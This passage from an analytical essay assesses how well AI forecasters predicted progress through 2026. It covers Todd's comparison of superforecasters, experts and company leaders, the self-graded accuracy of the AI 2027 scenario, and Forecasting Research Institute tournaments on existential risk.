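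In one of Todd's examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts were within the range he gave, and the other two were much too slow. He thinks he went wrong by placing his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal large gains later.

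His verdict that company leaders were only slightly optimistic is generous, at least by the standard he applies to everyone else. By his own account, things they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months, up to three times as long. Most of their forecasts were also public remarks, which are easier to interpret kindly in hindsight than numbers on a form.

The ranking of experts above superforecasters matches the 2022 tournament, but it may already be out of date. In LEAP's wave of April and May 2026, superforecasters forecast slightly faster progress than experts did on METR's measure, and their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. Superforecasters seem to have noticed that they had been too cautious.

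Todd scored forecasts over a period of unusually fast progress, which favored anyone who expected a lot of progress. If progress had stalled in 2025, the ranking would have been roughly reversed. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point. A ranking based on those questions would put the cautious forecasters much closer to the top.

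### AI 2027 against events

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) can also be checked against events, because it contains predictions, with dates, for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and much else. All five authors are on the safety side, and nobody asked ML researchers to write a rival scenario, so this tests only one group.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expressed the result as a pace relative to the AI 2027 scenario. If AI takes 16 months to make the progress that the scenario fits into 12, the pace is 75%. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. By August, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated it at 70 to 90%.

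The individual measures vary widely:

- **Revenue was ahead.** The scenario had the leading company at $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. For September 2026 it had $38 billion, when according to Todd Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.
- **Software benchmarks were behind.** The scenario had the best SWE-bench score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
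- **Company value was behind.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Politics was mostly wrong.** In the scenario, China brings its AI projects together under central control in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. Public concern about AI also grew much less than the authors expected.

The scenario's revenue forecast was far more accurate than that of the median respondent to AI Digest's survey, who predicted about half the real total. Both forecasts for SWE-bench were too high.

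The overall pace depends on how the authors combine these measures. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, but treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the August grading, they also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Those included the SWE-bench figure, one of the scenario's clearest misses, so the change in method, as well as faster progress, may have contributed to the rise since February.

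The hardest quantity to measure is how much AI speeds up AI research. In August the measured speed-up was far behind the scenario, partly because Lifland and colleagues had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, they estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI research did speed up during 2026, but such a large change in three months also shows that the earlier estimates were rough.

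Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, AI 2027. They published a spreadsheet of every prediction, and outsiders can check the revenue figures and benchmark scores. But they decided which predictions to include, how to group them and how much AI was helping researchers. Todd's view that AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts relies on their figure for the pace of progress. They did conclude that they had predicted progress that was too fast, which was not the most favorable result for them.

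AI 2027 is set in the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later, so a pace below 100% does not mean that their forecasts were too early. If anything, they were too cautious. The scenario has AI fully automating programming in early 2027, about two years after publication. If that took three years instead, until 2028, the average pace would be 67%. If it took five, the pace would be 40%. Kokotajlo's median for the scenario's central events was 2028, so a pace of 70 to 90% is slightly faster than he expected. It is much faster than Lifland expected, since his median for a similar programming milestone was 2030.

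This reading assumes the pace stays the same until the milestones arrive. The authors expected growth in computing power to slow, which would lower the pace, and AI's help with research to increase, which would raise it.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

People close to the field have usually forecast AI benchmarks better than generalists, although Steinhardt's contests are an exception and the gap had disappeared by LEAP's 2026 wave. The named safety analysts have good records over a year or two. No test scored ML researchers separately on the same questions, so none can show that the safety analysts did better than ML researchers.

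The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the winter of 2024–25, when the ESPAI researchers and AI Digest's respondents both happened to make predictions about mathematics. AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% within a year and were correct to within one percentage point. The ESPAI researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054 and were 28 years too late.

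The researchers had a much harder question than the safety-minded group, so the group's apparent lead may not reflect better forecasting. Todd, whose FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. AI Digest's respondents might have done no better if asked the researchers' question.

Even a clear result on short-term questions would not settle the larger disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on existential risk, with the most and least accurate forecasters about equally worried.

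In a smaller 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. Together they searched for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts, so this project comes closer than the other tests to isolating the views of AI safety analysts. However, the sceptics were mainly generalists rather than ML researchers.

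Those questions, and the next batch from the 2022 tournament, resolve by 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.
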